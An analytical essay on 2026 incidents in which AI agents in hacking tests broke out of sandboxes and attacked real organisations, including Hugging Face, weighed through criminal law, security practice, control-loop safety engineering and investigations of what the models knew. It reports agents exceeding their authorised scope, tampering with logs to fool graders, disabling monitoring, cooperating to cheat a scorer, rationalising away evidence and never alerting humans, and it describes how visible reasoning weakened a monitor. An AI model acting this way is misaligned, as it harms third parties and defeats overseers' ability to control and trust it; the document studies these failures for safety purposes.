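In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorized access, and thereby obtain information. That authorization must come from someone entitled to grant access to the computer, so Anthropic could not have authorized Claude to enter a stranger's database, however clearly it wrote the prompt.

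The statute does not define "without authorization", so the courts have had to. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had searched a license plate database for money, though his department allowed him to use it only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to enter that part of the system, whatever his reasons. It compared the question to whether a gate is up or down.

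An agent that did what the sergeant did would be a loss of control under the Tencent formula, since it used its access in a way its operator had forbidden, but it would not have crossed the line set by the statute. The Court left open whether only technical barriers can put a system off limits, or whether contracts and written policies can too. That question matters a great deal for agents because they often have passwords that give them access to far more than their instructions allow.

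Public websites are another difficulty. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court concluded that a company collecting data from public web pages was probably not accessing them without authorization, because there was no gate. The visa form and the police form were similarly open to the public. Using someone's access tokens to get into a paid database looks much more like going around a gate.

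This helps to explain why officials described the visa applications so differently. Curi and colleagues report that a State Department official said nobody had compromised or hacked the department's systems. A White House task force on AI spoke of "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. The official was describing how the applications got in, while the task force was describing what Anthropic's models had done with the government's systems. Both descriptions can be accurate, although "fraudulent" normally implies that somebody meant to deceive.

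The statute also requires intent, the requirement that an undirected attack fits least well. A useful comparison is the worm that Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released in 1988. It copied itself between computers much faster than he expected and crashed many of them. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld his conviction and ruled that prosecutors had to prove he intended to enter the computers without authorization, but not that he intended the damage.

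Someone who sends an agent into strangers' computers is, much like Morris, still to blame if the agent goes further than planned. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, intended an attack on a practice system that they had permission to attack, but the agent attacked somebody else. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, prosecutors should not charge a defendant with access without authorization unless the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at Anthropic knew those facts until the company read its transcripts.

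The model's knowledge does not help prosecutors much, because it does not automatically count as the operator's knowledge. Prosecutors would have an easier case if Northgate's staff learned that its agents were entering other companies' systems and let them continue.

Victims can sue under the same statute if they meet certain conditions, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year, but they can't sue under it for the negligent design of software. A company harmed by someone else's careless testing will therefore probably have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence. Negligence law fits the incidents of 2026 better, but its main issue is whether the operator took reasonable care, not whether an agent went outside an authorized set.

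### Software faults and hijacked agents

Critics can object that the authorization test counts far too many events as loss of control. Suppose a clerk at Pell enters the wrong fuel surcharge, and the company's AI billing agent overcharges 400 customers. Pell did not authorize those charges, the charges changed the customers' accounts, and no safeguard stopped them. The test would classify this as a loss of control, though most people would call it a billing error.

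The same complaint applies to the Tencent experiments, because the software around the model removed the rules. In the website repair job, all five models crossed the limit in every run once the rule was missing. Since every model failed in the same way, the likely cause is the summary, and it seems unfair to blame the models for ignoring a rule they no longer had.

On other jobs, however, the models behaved differently from one another. In one, the operator wanted a recommendation about accounts suspected of coordinated abuse, and the shortened summary left out the ban on suspending them. One model asked for approval anyway, and another suspended five accounts. A cautious model can partly make up for a missing rule, so the fault is not entirely in the software.

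A supporter of the test can also argue that it doesn't matter which part failed. Bollinger and colleagues treat control as a property of the whole arrangement in which a model works. On that view, an operator who wrongly believes a rule is in force has lost some control, whether the model ignored the rule or never saw it. This seems right, but it brings "loss of control" very close to "malfunction", which already covers systems that fail to do what their users intended.

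Hijacked agents raise a similar problem. When Pell's agent follows an attacker's hidden instruction and sends out the customer list, it goes beyond what Pell authorized, so under the formula this is a loss of control. It is also misuse by the attacker, who has more control over the agent at that moment than Pell does. The formula doesn't capture the attacker's role because it refers only to the operator's limits.

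The usual reply is to keep the broad label and record severity separately. Pell could enter the billing error as a loss of control with trivial harm, and the theft of its customer list as one with greater harm. Ying and colleagues already sort the crossings by mechanism, such as reaching outside the task's scope, acting before approval, or publishing after an order to stop. They do not score severity, so the deletion of three emails and an unapproved change to a live website each count as one crossing.

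This reply works well inside a company, where engineers can read the whole record and would rather have too many entries than too few. It works less well when people hear the label without the record. A regulator who hears that Pell had 400 losses of control last year will not guess that they came from one wrong surcharge. Severity also leaves out the cause, which an engineer needs to know to decide whether to retrain the model, repair the summary or keep strangers' instructions away from the agent.

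## The view that these are security failures

An engineer repairing the damage from one of these incidents would probably start with the test environment. The testers told the agents to hack, switched off the usual safeguards and relied on environments that had security flaws. Under the containment test, these conditions explain the break-ins well enough, and the events were security failures because the technical limits around the agents failed. The remedy is therefore to improve those limits.

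Many professional network defenders take this view. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by Insikt Group, the research division of the security company Recorded Future, grants that the agents did something new by planning and running a long attack on their own. But their techniques were mostly familiar. Like human intruders, they exploited flaws, stole credentials and moved from one machine to the next. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered were part of failed attempts. The agents could fail this often and still succeed because they did not get tired and needed only a few attempts to work.

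Insikt Group accepts that OpenAI may have had to remove the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. It argues that a tester who removes one protection should strengthen the others, through strict network isolation, separate credentials, limits on computing resources, live monitoring and automatic shutdown when an agent crosses a boundary. For example, Northgate, the imaginary developer, could give each agent a password that opens only one practice machine, so that misusing the password would give the agent little further access.

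Ross McKerchar of Sophos, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, described OpenAI's case as "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and thought Anthropic's first three incidents supported the same view. In those incidents, Claude got into companies' systems through common flaws such as weak passwords, reused credentials and an exposed debugging page. McKerchar argued that the controls that stop a human intruder also stop an agent. He advised companies to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until they have shown that it can't.

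The advisory firm Forrester wants companies to manage such tests as offensive operations. Before a test begins, they should explicitly authorize it, check the containment, decide when to abort, and plan how to notify outsiders if something goes wrong.

All three companies sell security products or advice. Recorded Future's article promotes a webinar, McKerchar's promotes a Sophos report, and Forrester's promotes the firm's framework for securing agents. A company that sells monitoring has an incentive to conclude that more monitoring was needed. The diagnosis may still be right, but this incentive is a reason to check it against evidence from OpenAI, which had little to gain from admitting to poor security.

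### Would ordinary precautions have been enough?

OpenAI's account supports much of the practitioners' case. The agents made much of their progress using a shared credential, a publicly known Linux flaw and key material left in readable storage. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring, which reads models' chains of thought, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its search methods after it knew what to look for.

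IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on the warnings OpenAI missed. This criticism is slightly different because it implies that even flawed containment might have been enough if people had reacted when it failed.

However, OpenAI did take some familiar precautions, and they failed. On July 5 and 6, it removed the shared credential from new research work, blocked the vulnerable parts of the package store Artifactory, and restricted what agents could request from it. The agents soon got back onto the internet through flaws that OpenAI could not have repaired because nobody had known about them.

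A practitioner can reply that OpenAI should have removed Artifactory from the tests, as it did after July 20, so that an unknown flaw in it would not have mattered. This is probably right, but it is a much stricter standard than keeping software up to date, and it shows that "ordinary precautions" can mean anything from changing a password to rebuilding the test environment. OpenAI now favors several independent controls for each purpose because it assumes that any one of them may fail.

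### Loss of control as a fault in a control loop

Safety engineers can describe these failures without treating "security failure" and "loss of control" as competing labels. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies to AI a method that safety engineers have used for decades in other industries. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a theory of why accidents happen, associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a procedure for finding hazards that is based on this theory.

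The theory describes a system as a loop. A controller sends commands to a controlled process to keep it within limits, called safety constraints, and gets information back through sensors. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, its beliefs about how the process works. In a car, the driver is the controller, and the process model includes beliefs about the road. A driver who thinks an icy road is dry may brake too late, even though nothing in the car is broken. In this theory, people have lost control whenever a system they are supposed to control leaves its safety constraints.

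Barrett and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. The loss they want to prevent is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a plot that nobody has identified. The agency's staff can make four kinds of mistake:

- They fail to withdraw or modify an agent that is missing plots.
- They update the agent when it doesn't need updating, which causes new errors.
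- They withdraw or modify a bad agent too late.
- They withdraw the agent but put it back into service too soon.

The method also covers commands that people give correctly but the system does not carry out, for example because an AI resists shutdown.

The same procedure works fairly well for the attack on Hugging Face. The loss is that an outside company's data is no longer secret, and the hazard is an agent in a hacking test that can reach computers outside the test. OpenAI's staff are the controller, and they can stop test runs, revoke credentials and change network rules. Their sensors are alerts, logs and colleagues who notice something odd. The next step is to look for unsafe commands, including cases where nobody gave a command that was needed.

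| Date in 2026 | What staff could see | What they did | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Agents needed software packages | Gave many agents the same Artifactory credential | A command that created a hazard |
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Nothing that ended the activity | Missing command |
| June 27 | An alert, which they traced to an ExploitGym run | Advised that the run could continue | Missing command |
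| July 5 | Artifactory had crashed, with signs of a takeover | Took it offline and revoked credentials | Late, nine days after agents became administrators |
| July 7 | A rebuilt Artifactory | Resumed hacking tests | A pause that ended too soon |
| July 11 to 13 | No alert that led them to the attack | Nothing | Missing command, for lack of information |
| July 20 | Evidence that linked their agents to Hugging Face | Stopped ExploitGym | Late, a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out |

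The last step is to ask why each fault happened. Leaders who did not know about the message board had no reason to expect a joint attack when they decided to resume testing on July 7, though the decision looks reckless now. Barrett and colleagues list underestimating an AI's abilities among the common errors in a process model.

The agents also tried to interfere with the information coming back. According to METR, within four hours they had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, including by tampering with logs. OpenAI says that none of the tampering that it found changed the logs its graders and monitors saw, and that the agents were mostly trying to fool automatic graders, not people. Those logs therefore stayed intact, but nobody acted on what they could have shown.

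In this analysis, the June 27 advice is one of the ways OpenAI lost control of its agents. The agents' habit of probing whatever software they could reach is another, because OpenAI's process model did not include it. An investigator can record both without deciding which was the "real" cause.

Leveson warns against fixing only the event that triggered an accident, and recommends looking for the organizational problems that let the controls become inadequate. OpenAI's repairs of July 5 and 6 were the kind of response she warns against. They closed the known flaws in Artifactory but did not address the agents' cooperation or the reasons earlier reports had not reached the right people. OpenAI's August plan is closer to her advice. It calls for rules on who must hear about misaligned behavior and who may halt a test, and for staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within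 30 minutes.

Barrett and colleagues developed their list of causes for a simple loop in which people oversee one AI system in operation. They left out training and interactions among several agents, both of which mattered in July. They also do not try to solve alignment, so an analyst can use their method to record that a model pursued the wrong goal, but not to learn how to train a better model.

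The method also defines loss of control too broadly to separate AI accidents from other accidents. A boiler overheating because its operator misread a gauge would count too. The method can help OpenAI decide what to repair, but it does not help a regulator decide which accidents belong in a separate category for AI.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which are, roughly, things that endanger or obstruct the community at large. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky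 ones.

Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI knew that its models could behave unpredictably, deceptively and destructively, yet tested them without proper oversight in an environment they could break out of. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant monitoring. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him at a press conference: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

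Bonta makes the practitioners' argument in legal form, but unlike them he uses the term "loss of control". He alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and he complains that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In his view, a company can lose control of an AI system and still be to blame for it.

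The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. The number would probably be zero under the recovery test, but it could easily be higher than 80 under the Tencent formula. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information. OpenAI will be able to contest these allegations in court.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misaligned behavior. This answer may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. But it does little to rebut the charge that the problem was foreseeable, because a lab should plan for a problem that every lab knows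 about.

### Why the agents attacked a stranger

The main objection to the containment view, as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED put it, is that OpenAI told its models to hack but did not tell them "to leave the building or to break into another company's servers". A hole in the sandbox explains how the agent got out, but not why it then attacked Hugging Face.

Forrester blames reduced refusals and failed containment for the incident, but also writes that the models' intent matters more than their techniques. OpenAI described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The British test is even harder to explain as a containment failure, because AISI had opened internet access on purpose and its sandbox held, yet an agent tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's software. The only thing to blame was the decision to trust the agents with more access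 than they could safely have.

Defenders of the view reply that designers should assume a model will misbehave, and don't need to know why in order to contain it. Recorded Future advises companies to treat prompts and refusals as one layer of protection and to build containment that works even when a model behaves unexpectedly. This reply is convincing for hacking tests, because the testers have deliberately made the model more dangerous and can usually give it a simulated internet to attack.

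This view is less convincing for agents doing ordinary work. Pell Freight's agent must read mail, change bookings and visit other companies' websites to be useful, so Pell has to rely partly on how the agent behaves. Agents can also attack the safeguards. According to Boone, Bonta's lawsuit cites OpenAI's report from early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The protection a monitor gives therefore depends partly on whether the agent tries to switch it off. McKerchar partly accounts for this. He prefers fixed technical controls where they are possible, but thinks a model's own guardrails have real security value as a further layer.

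### Evidence that separates the two explanations

The available evidence mostly suggests that poor containment does not fully explain these incidents. If it did, any sufficiently capable model would behave in about the same way in the same poorly contained environment, and changing its training or instructions would make little difference.

AISI's test comes closest to a fair comparison between models because it gave seven of them the same kind of access. Only two, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, acted against real people or organizations. Some of the other five may have lacked the skill to do so, so the comparison is suggestive at best. McKerchar notes that Anthropic's models also differed in how they reacted to signs that a target was real.

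OpenAI has more direct evidence from training. It reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the model had probed forbidden infrastructure increasingly often as training went on. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it to a practice social media site, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had unrestricted rights over the machine, used them to give itself the same rights, and changed the time. The training process rewarded it for this. A model rewarded this way many times learns to force its way around broken tasks, and many ExploitGym tasks seem to have been impossible.

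After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the software and instructions from OpenAI's commercial products, which encourage them to stay within bounds. If that result holds up, much of the behavior depended on how OpenAI had set up and instructed the models, not only on the holes in the sandbox. But the experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI changed the software and instructions together, so it is unclear which helped. Among tens of thousands of agents, some could still attack even after a 100-fold drop, which is a good reason to want strong containment as well.

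None of this proves that the rewards in training caused the attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to determine whether such misbehavior comes from particular training runs and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators could train two versions of a model, rewarding only one for forcing its way around broken tasks, and put both in the same leaky sandbox with a simulated internet. If both versions broke out and attacked strangers, the security practitioners would have a much stronger case.

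## The view that what matters is what the AI knew and pursued

Suppose two of Pell Freight's agents discover that a rival company has left its customer database open to the internet. Both write that the data belongs to somebody else. One then goes back to work, while the other copies the data because it would help with the task. An engineer who inspected only the database would find the same missing password in both cases. But under the knowledge and aim test, only the agent that copied the data has crossed the line, because it knowingly went past a limit in pursuit of a goal.

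People who hold this view can still care about containment. In its October follow-up on its July incident, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. But it investigated the model's alignment separately, partly because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervising them. An engineer can fix a sandbox flaw in an afternoon, but a model that disregards limits it knows about may do so again in its next task, where the containment is different or absent.

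### Goals, knowledge, recklessness and intent

The phrase "knew and pursued" covers several things that an investigator has to keep apart.

Goal-directedness is the easiest to see. A goal-directed agent keeps working toward a result and changes its methods when something blocks it. Claude Mythos 5 did this when it tried to register on PyPI. After many email providers had not worked and it could not pay for a phone number, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked.

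Here, an agent knows about a limit if it has information about the limit that can affect what it does. It may mention the limit, answer correctly when asked about it, or behave differently when someone changes the information.

A reckless agent has evidence that it may be doing harm and continues anyway. Investigators can test for this by strengthening the evidence and seeing whether the agent's behavior changes. Anthropic uses "reckless" a little more loosely, for a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. Criminal law usually also requires that the person was aware of the risk.

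Intent is narrower. An agent intends a result if it is working toward it, either as an end in itself or as a step toward something else. If Pell's agent parks a truck where it happens to block a neighbor's gate, the agent did not intend to block the gate, but if it sends the truck back every time the neighbor has it moved, it probably does intend to block it.

This view doesn't require deciding whether an AI is conscious. For example, a chess program works toward checkmate and changes its plans when its opponent blocks them, whether or not it is conscious.

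An agent can also meet one of these criteria but not another. OpenAI's agents clearly intended to get into Hugging Face's servers, since they worked at it for days, but this does not show that they intended to hurt the company.

### Anthropic's first diagnosis

Anthropic changed its mind about its own incidents within six weeks, and the change turned on these distinctions.

On July 30, a week after starting its review, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) Anthropic thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. Its prompts had told them they had no internet access, and hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence of a real one. The models had been told to attack a target,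 and none had pursued a goal of its own.

Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models, the internal research model, had stopped on its own. It warned that this was not a controlled comparison, but thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately.

Even then, this diagnosis fit Mythos 5 poorly. Anthropic conceded that, whatever the model believed, it went further to publish its package than it ideally should have. A human participant would probably have realized that this was no longer just an exercise.

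### The diagnosis of September 9

By September 9, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They were reckless, and they interpreted evidence selectively to justify what they were doing. The company also regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic still thought that isolating the test environments would have prevented the incidents, and it still found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task. The two diagnoses differ mainly on whether the models made an honest mistake. If the models misread their situation only when the mistake suited them, improving the test environment would not be enough to correct the problem.

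To find out which kind of mistake this was, Anthropic applied several methods to the three incidents it had disclosed in July. It has examined the fourth incident, from January, only briefly.

### Reading the chain of thought

The researchers began with the text the models had written between actions. At action 81 of nearly 1,900, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". It next reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. According to Anthropic's July account, the model's reasons were poor. It did not recognize the organizations that had issued the sites' genuine security certificates, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. When security scanners later installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

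The internal research model reached the internet while looking for its practice target, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then put more effort into checking whether this internet was real, spending roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on tests, but wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica.

Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website, and it later counted 433 users, whom it also called real. But it assumed the organizers had made the site part of the exercise.

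The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abort the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped it each time. It never described its surroundings as a simulation, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, and it did not ask in any of them whether it had permission. This is partly why Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the other three.

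A chain of thought can mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through an AI monitor that looks for sabotage and serious recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results. The reasoning made the monitor much less effective, and it may also have misled Anthropic's own researchers in July.

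### Asking the model

The researchers also cut the transcripts off at chosen points, inserted a question as if a person had interrupted the test, and recorded how the model answered.

Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. The figure had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, more than a thousand actions later. Anthropic takes the early answers as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful.

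But the answers did not reliably show what the model believed. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% when asked why it was going ahead.

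Opus 4.7 said in 89% of answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it had authorization to enter the company's system. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. This shows that the model could work out the right answer, but it is weak evidence that the model already knew it, because the question practically supplies the answer.

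The internal model's answers show that a stated principle may do little to constrain a model's behavior. When asked whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real, the model answered no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it continued the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was not real or by narrowing what it would do.

Anthropic found that the wording of a question often changed the answer. Investigators can therefore learn more from how the answers vary than from any single answer.

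### Showing the evidence out of context

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize a real system, the researchers took each result the model had received during the incident and showed it, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate copy of the same model. The copies labeled 79% of the results as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled evidence as real in only three cases, or 1% of its actions. It had described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

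The same comparison for the internal model, limited to the period when it was investigating its surroundings, gave 66% against 31%. When the researchers replayed this period, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so its original conclusion was not a chance result.

These gaps show that the models could recognize the evidence, but the gaps probably overstate the bias. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each result was real, while the original model was busy with other things and had read a prompt saying it had no internet access. A sensible person who trusted that prompt would also discount some signs of a real network, but would be unlikely to discount nearly all of them over more than a thousand actions.

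### Rerunning the incident with edited evidence

The most informative experiments changed what a model had seen and then let it continue. If a model goes ahead only because it thinks its target is fake, strong signs that the target is real should stop it. The table gives the share of reruns in which each model went ahead.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the upload | Nothing | About 45% |
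| | Added signs of a real system | About 45% |
| | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7, attacking the real company | Nothing | 69% |
| | Added a record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| | Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| | Added a note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal model, where it originally stopped | Nothing | 94.5% |
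| | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | 100% |
| | Put a statement that the target was real into the model's own reasoning | 0% |

The added signs raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead just as often. It gave up the upload only when the evidence showed conclusively that the target was real, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns. This is fairly strong evidence that the model was reckless, but weaker evidence that it knew it was attacking real people, because it did give up the upload when it was certain.

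Opus 4.7's behavior depended on permission, not on whether the company was real. After the banner appeared, most of its remaining activity was reading, such as browsing public pages. More serious acts, such as changing data or trying to get around a login, fell from about 21% to 2%. The model raised the question of permission on its own in only 1.5% of reruns. So Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real, but it did not check whether the company was off limits and apparently did not know that it was.

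The internal model's decision to stop had encouraged Anthropic in July, but the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Anthropic points out that it might still have stopped later. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 200 actions about two times in three. But if its decisions depend heavily on its earlier ones, it might never stop. Similarly, Google's report that Gemini stopped after recognizing real companies describes a single run, which does not show how often the model would do that.

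In another test, the researchers gave the internal model permission to abandon a broken task without penalty. When it had just discovered that its target was gone, it gave up every time. This suggests that the model was not determined to attack anyone, and that the lack of a penalty-free way to quit contributed to the attack.

The researchers also reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of reruns right after reading the reminder, but in only 40% after three more turns. In the Tencent experiments, agents crossed limits mostly when they could no longer see the rules. Mythos 5 could still see the rule, but a few turns of its own activity were often enough to override it.

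Each of these reruns begins partway through an incident, so some of the bad behavior may come from the model continuing what it had already started. Another Claude model often invented the computers' replies, and AI graders scored most of the results. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between edited and unedited versions more than any single rate, which seems right, because an overly harsh grader will affect both versions.

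### Looking inside the models

Finally, Anthropic examined activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. One tool turns these into a written description. Another measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a given word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, but in 44 of these (19%) the written descriptions indicated a real environment. The other tool found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often than in comparison text (11.6% against 8.2%), although the model had written nothing hesitant. The descriptions repeatedly referred to rationalization in 4% of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions. One described the model as "building a justification for continuing".

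That phrase is limited evidence, because the tool's output is sometimes false and a model writing an argument for continuing is building a justification whether or not it believes the argument. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. They point in the same direction as the other experiments, but an investigator with only the activations could not tell what the model believed.

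### Reproducing the behavior

The reruns all began with a real incident, so Anthropic also built similar situations from scratch. In one, the model had to capture a flag that it could reach only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

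In coding tasks that had nothing to do with hacking, Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox's boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely of its models to attempt this, but it also reports a rate of 70% for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These rates do not predict how often the models would do such things in actual work, because an AI auditor ran the scenarios and was trying to bring out bad behavior. More seriously, whenever a model caused severe harm in these tests, it had first written, correctly, that the systems or the people were fake. Anthropic therefore cannot tell from these tests what the model would have done to people it believed were real.

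Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, got closer to an answer. They rebuilt AISI's test, in which Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's project. The model again often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for believing this. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. Anthropic published its own assessment of AISI's test the same day and, according to Arghire (2026) in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, called the model's behavior severe.

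Anthropic's comparison of different training for the same model also bears on whether poor containment was the whole explanation. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, rewarding it only for accepting failure. A second version skipped these exercises and was also penalized for unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it more usable, but now believes that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. It later gave a half-trained version of the model a wider set of such exercises, and that version's biased reasoning averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but this is decent evidence that training affected how the model treated inconvenient facts.

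### What METR learned about OpenAI's agents

METR had to answer similar questions about the attack on Hugging Face with fewer methods. Its investigators visited OpenAI three times between July 29 and August 16 and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. Because OpenAI had closed off access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, the investigators could read what those agents had written but could not question them or rerun their decisions. OpenAI did not pay METR but provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, so METR paraphrased the rest.

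METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 in helping their peers. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or transcripts was the main motive for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and they think the two main motives were often hard to tell apart.

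The agents wrongly thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out.

The agents did not misunderstand their instructions, which told them to use only one specified flaw. METR found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that vetoed a plan to email a researcher through a hacked account because it considered this social engineering. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but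 none did.

This makes the attack on Hugging Face a clearer case of loss of control, under the knowledge and aim test, than anything at Anthropic. Mythos 5 wrote that its target was fake, and Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was acceptable to attack. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they were crossing a limit and crossed it anyway. But METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this awareness, so it is not known how many of the roughly 700 attacking agents had it.

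### How far to trust the transcripts

The AI agents that read the transcripts for METR ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that its AI analysts had lied, but was not confident it would have noticed.

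Agents had also altered some of the records, and METR found false entries in about 7% of its transcripts. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's assurance that the logs its graders and monitors saw were unaffected. All the false entries METR found were small tests that were easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

These problems matter more for proving what the agents knew than for proving that the break-in happened. Hugging Face has its own records of what happened on its servers, so a false entry at OpenAI could not hide the break-in. But only OpenAI has the agents' reasoning text, so an investigator who wants to prove what they knew depends on that company's files. The text is somewhat more credible because the agents apparently took little interest in changing it.

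### Whose goal it has to be

Some versions of this view require both a knowing violation and a goal of the agent's own. In July, Anthropic counted the absence of such a goal in its models' favor, and in its September assessment it still treats that absence as a reason to consider the incidents less severe.

What an AI knew and pursued is a reasonable guide to how alarming an incident is, but a poor test of whether it was a security breach or a loss of control. An employee who forges a signature to meet his boss's sales target is pursuing only the goal his boss gave him. The forgery is still his doing, and his boss can no longer rely on him. Operators assign tasks constantly, and an agent that will break into strangers' computers to finish one is dangerous for the same reason.

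OpenAI's agents are harder to classify. Many worked for the group instead of on their own tasks, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for others. This looks like pursuing a goal that nobody had assigned, but the agents may have taken other agents' requests as instructions. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases, and METR did not investigate whether this explained the behavior.

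### Convenient beliefs

If only a knowing violation counts as loss of control, an agent can avoid that classification by reasoning badly. Mythos 5 would be judged less severely than OpenAI's agents because it convinced itself that it was in a simulation and they did not. That would be a strange result, and developers would have little reason to train their models out of this kind of reasoning.

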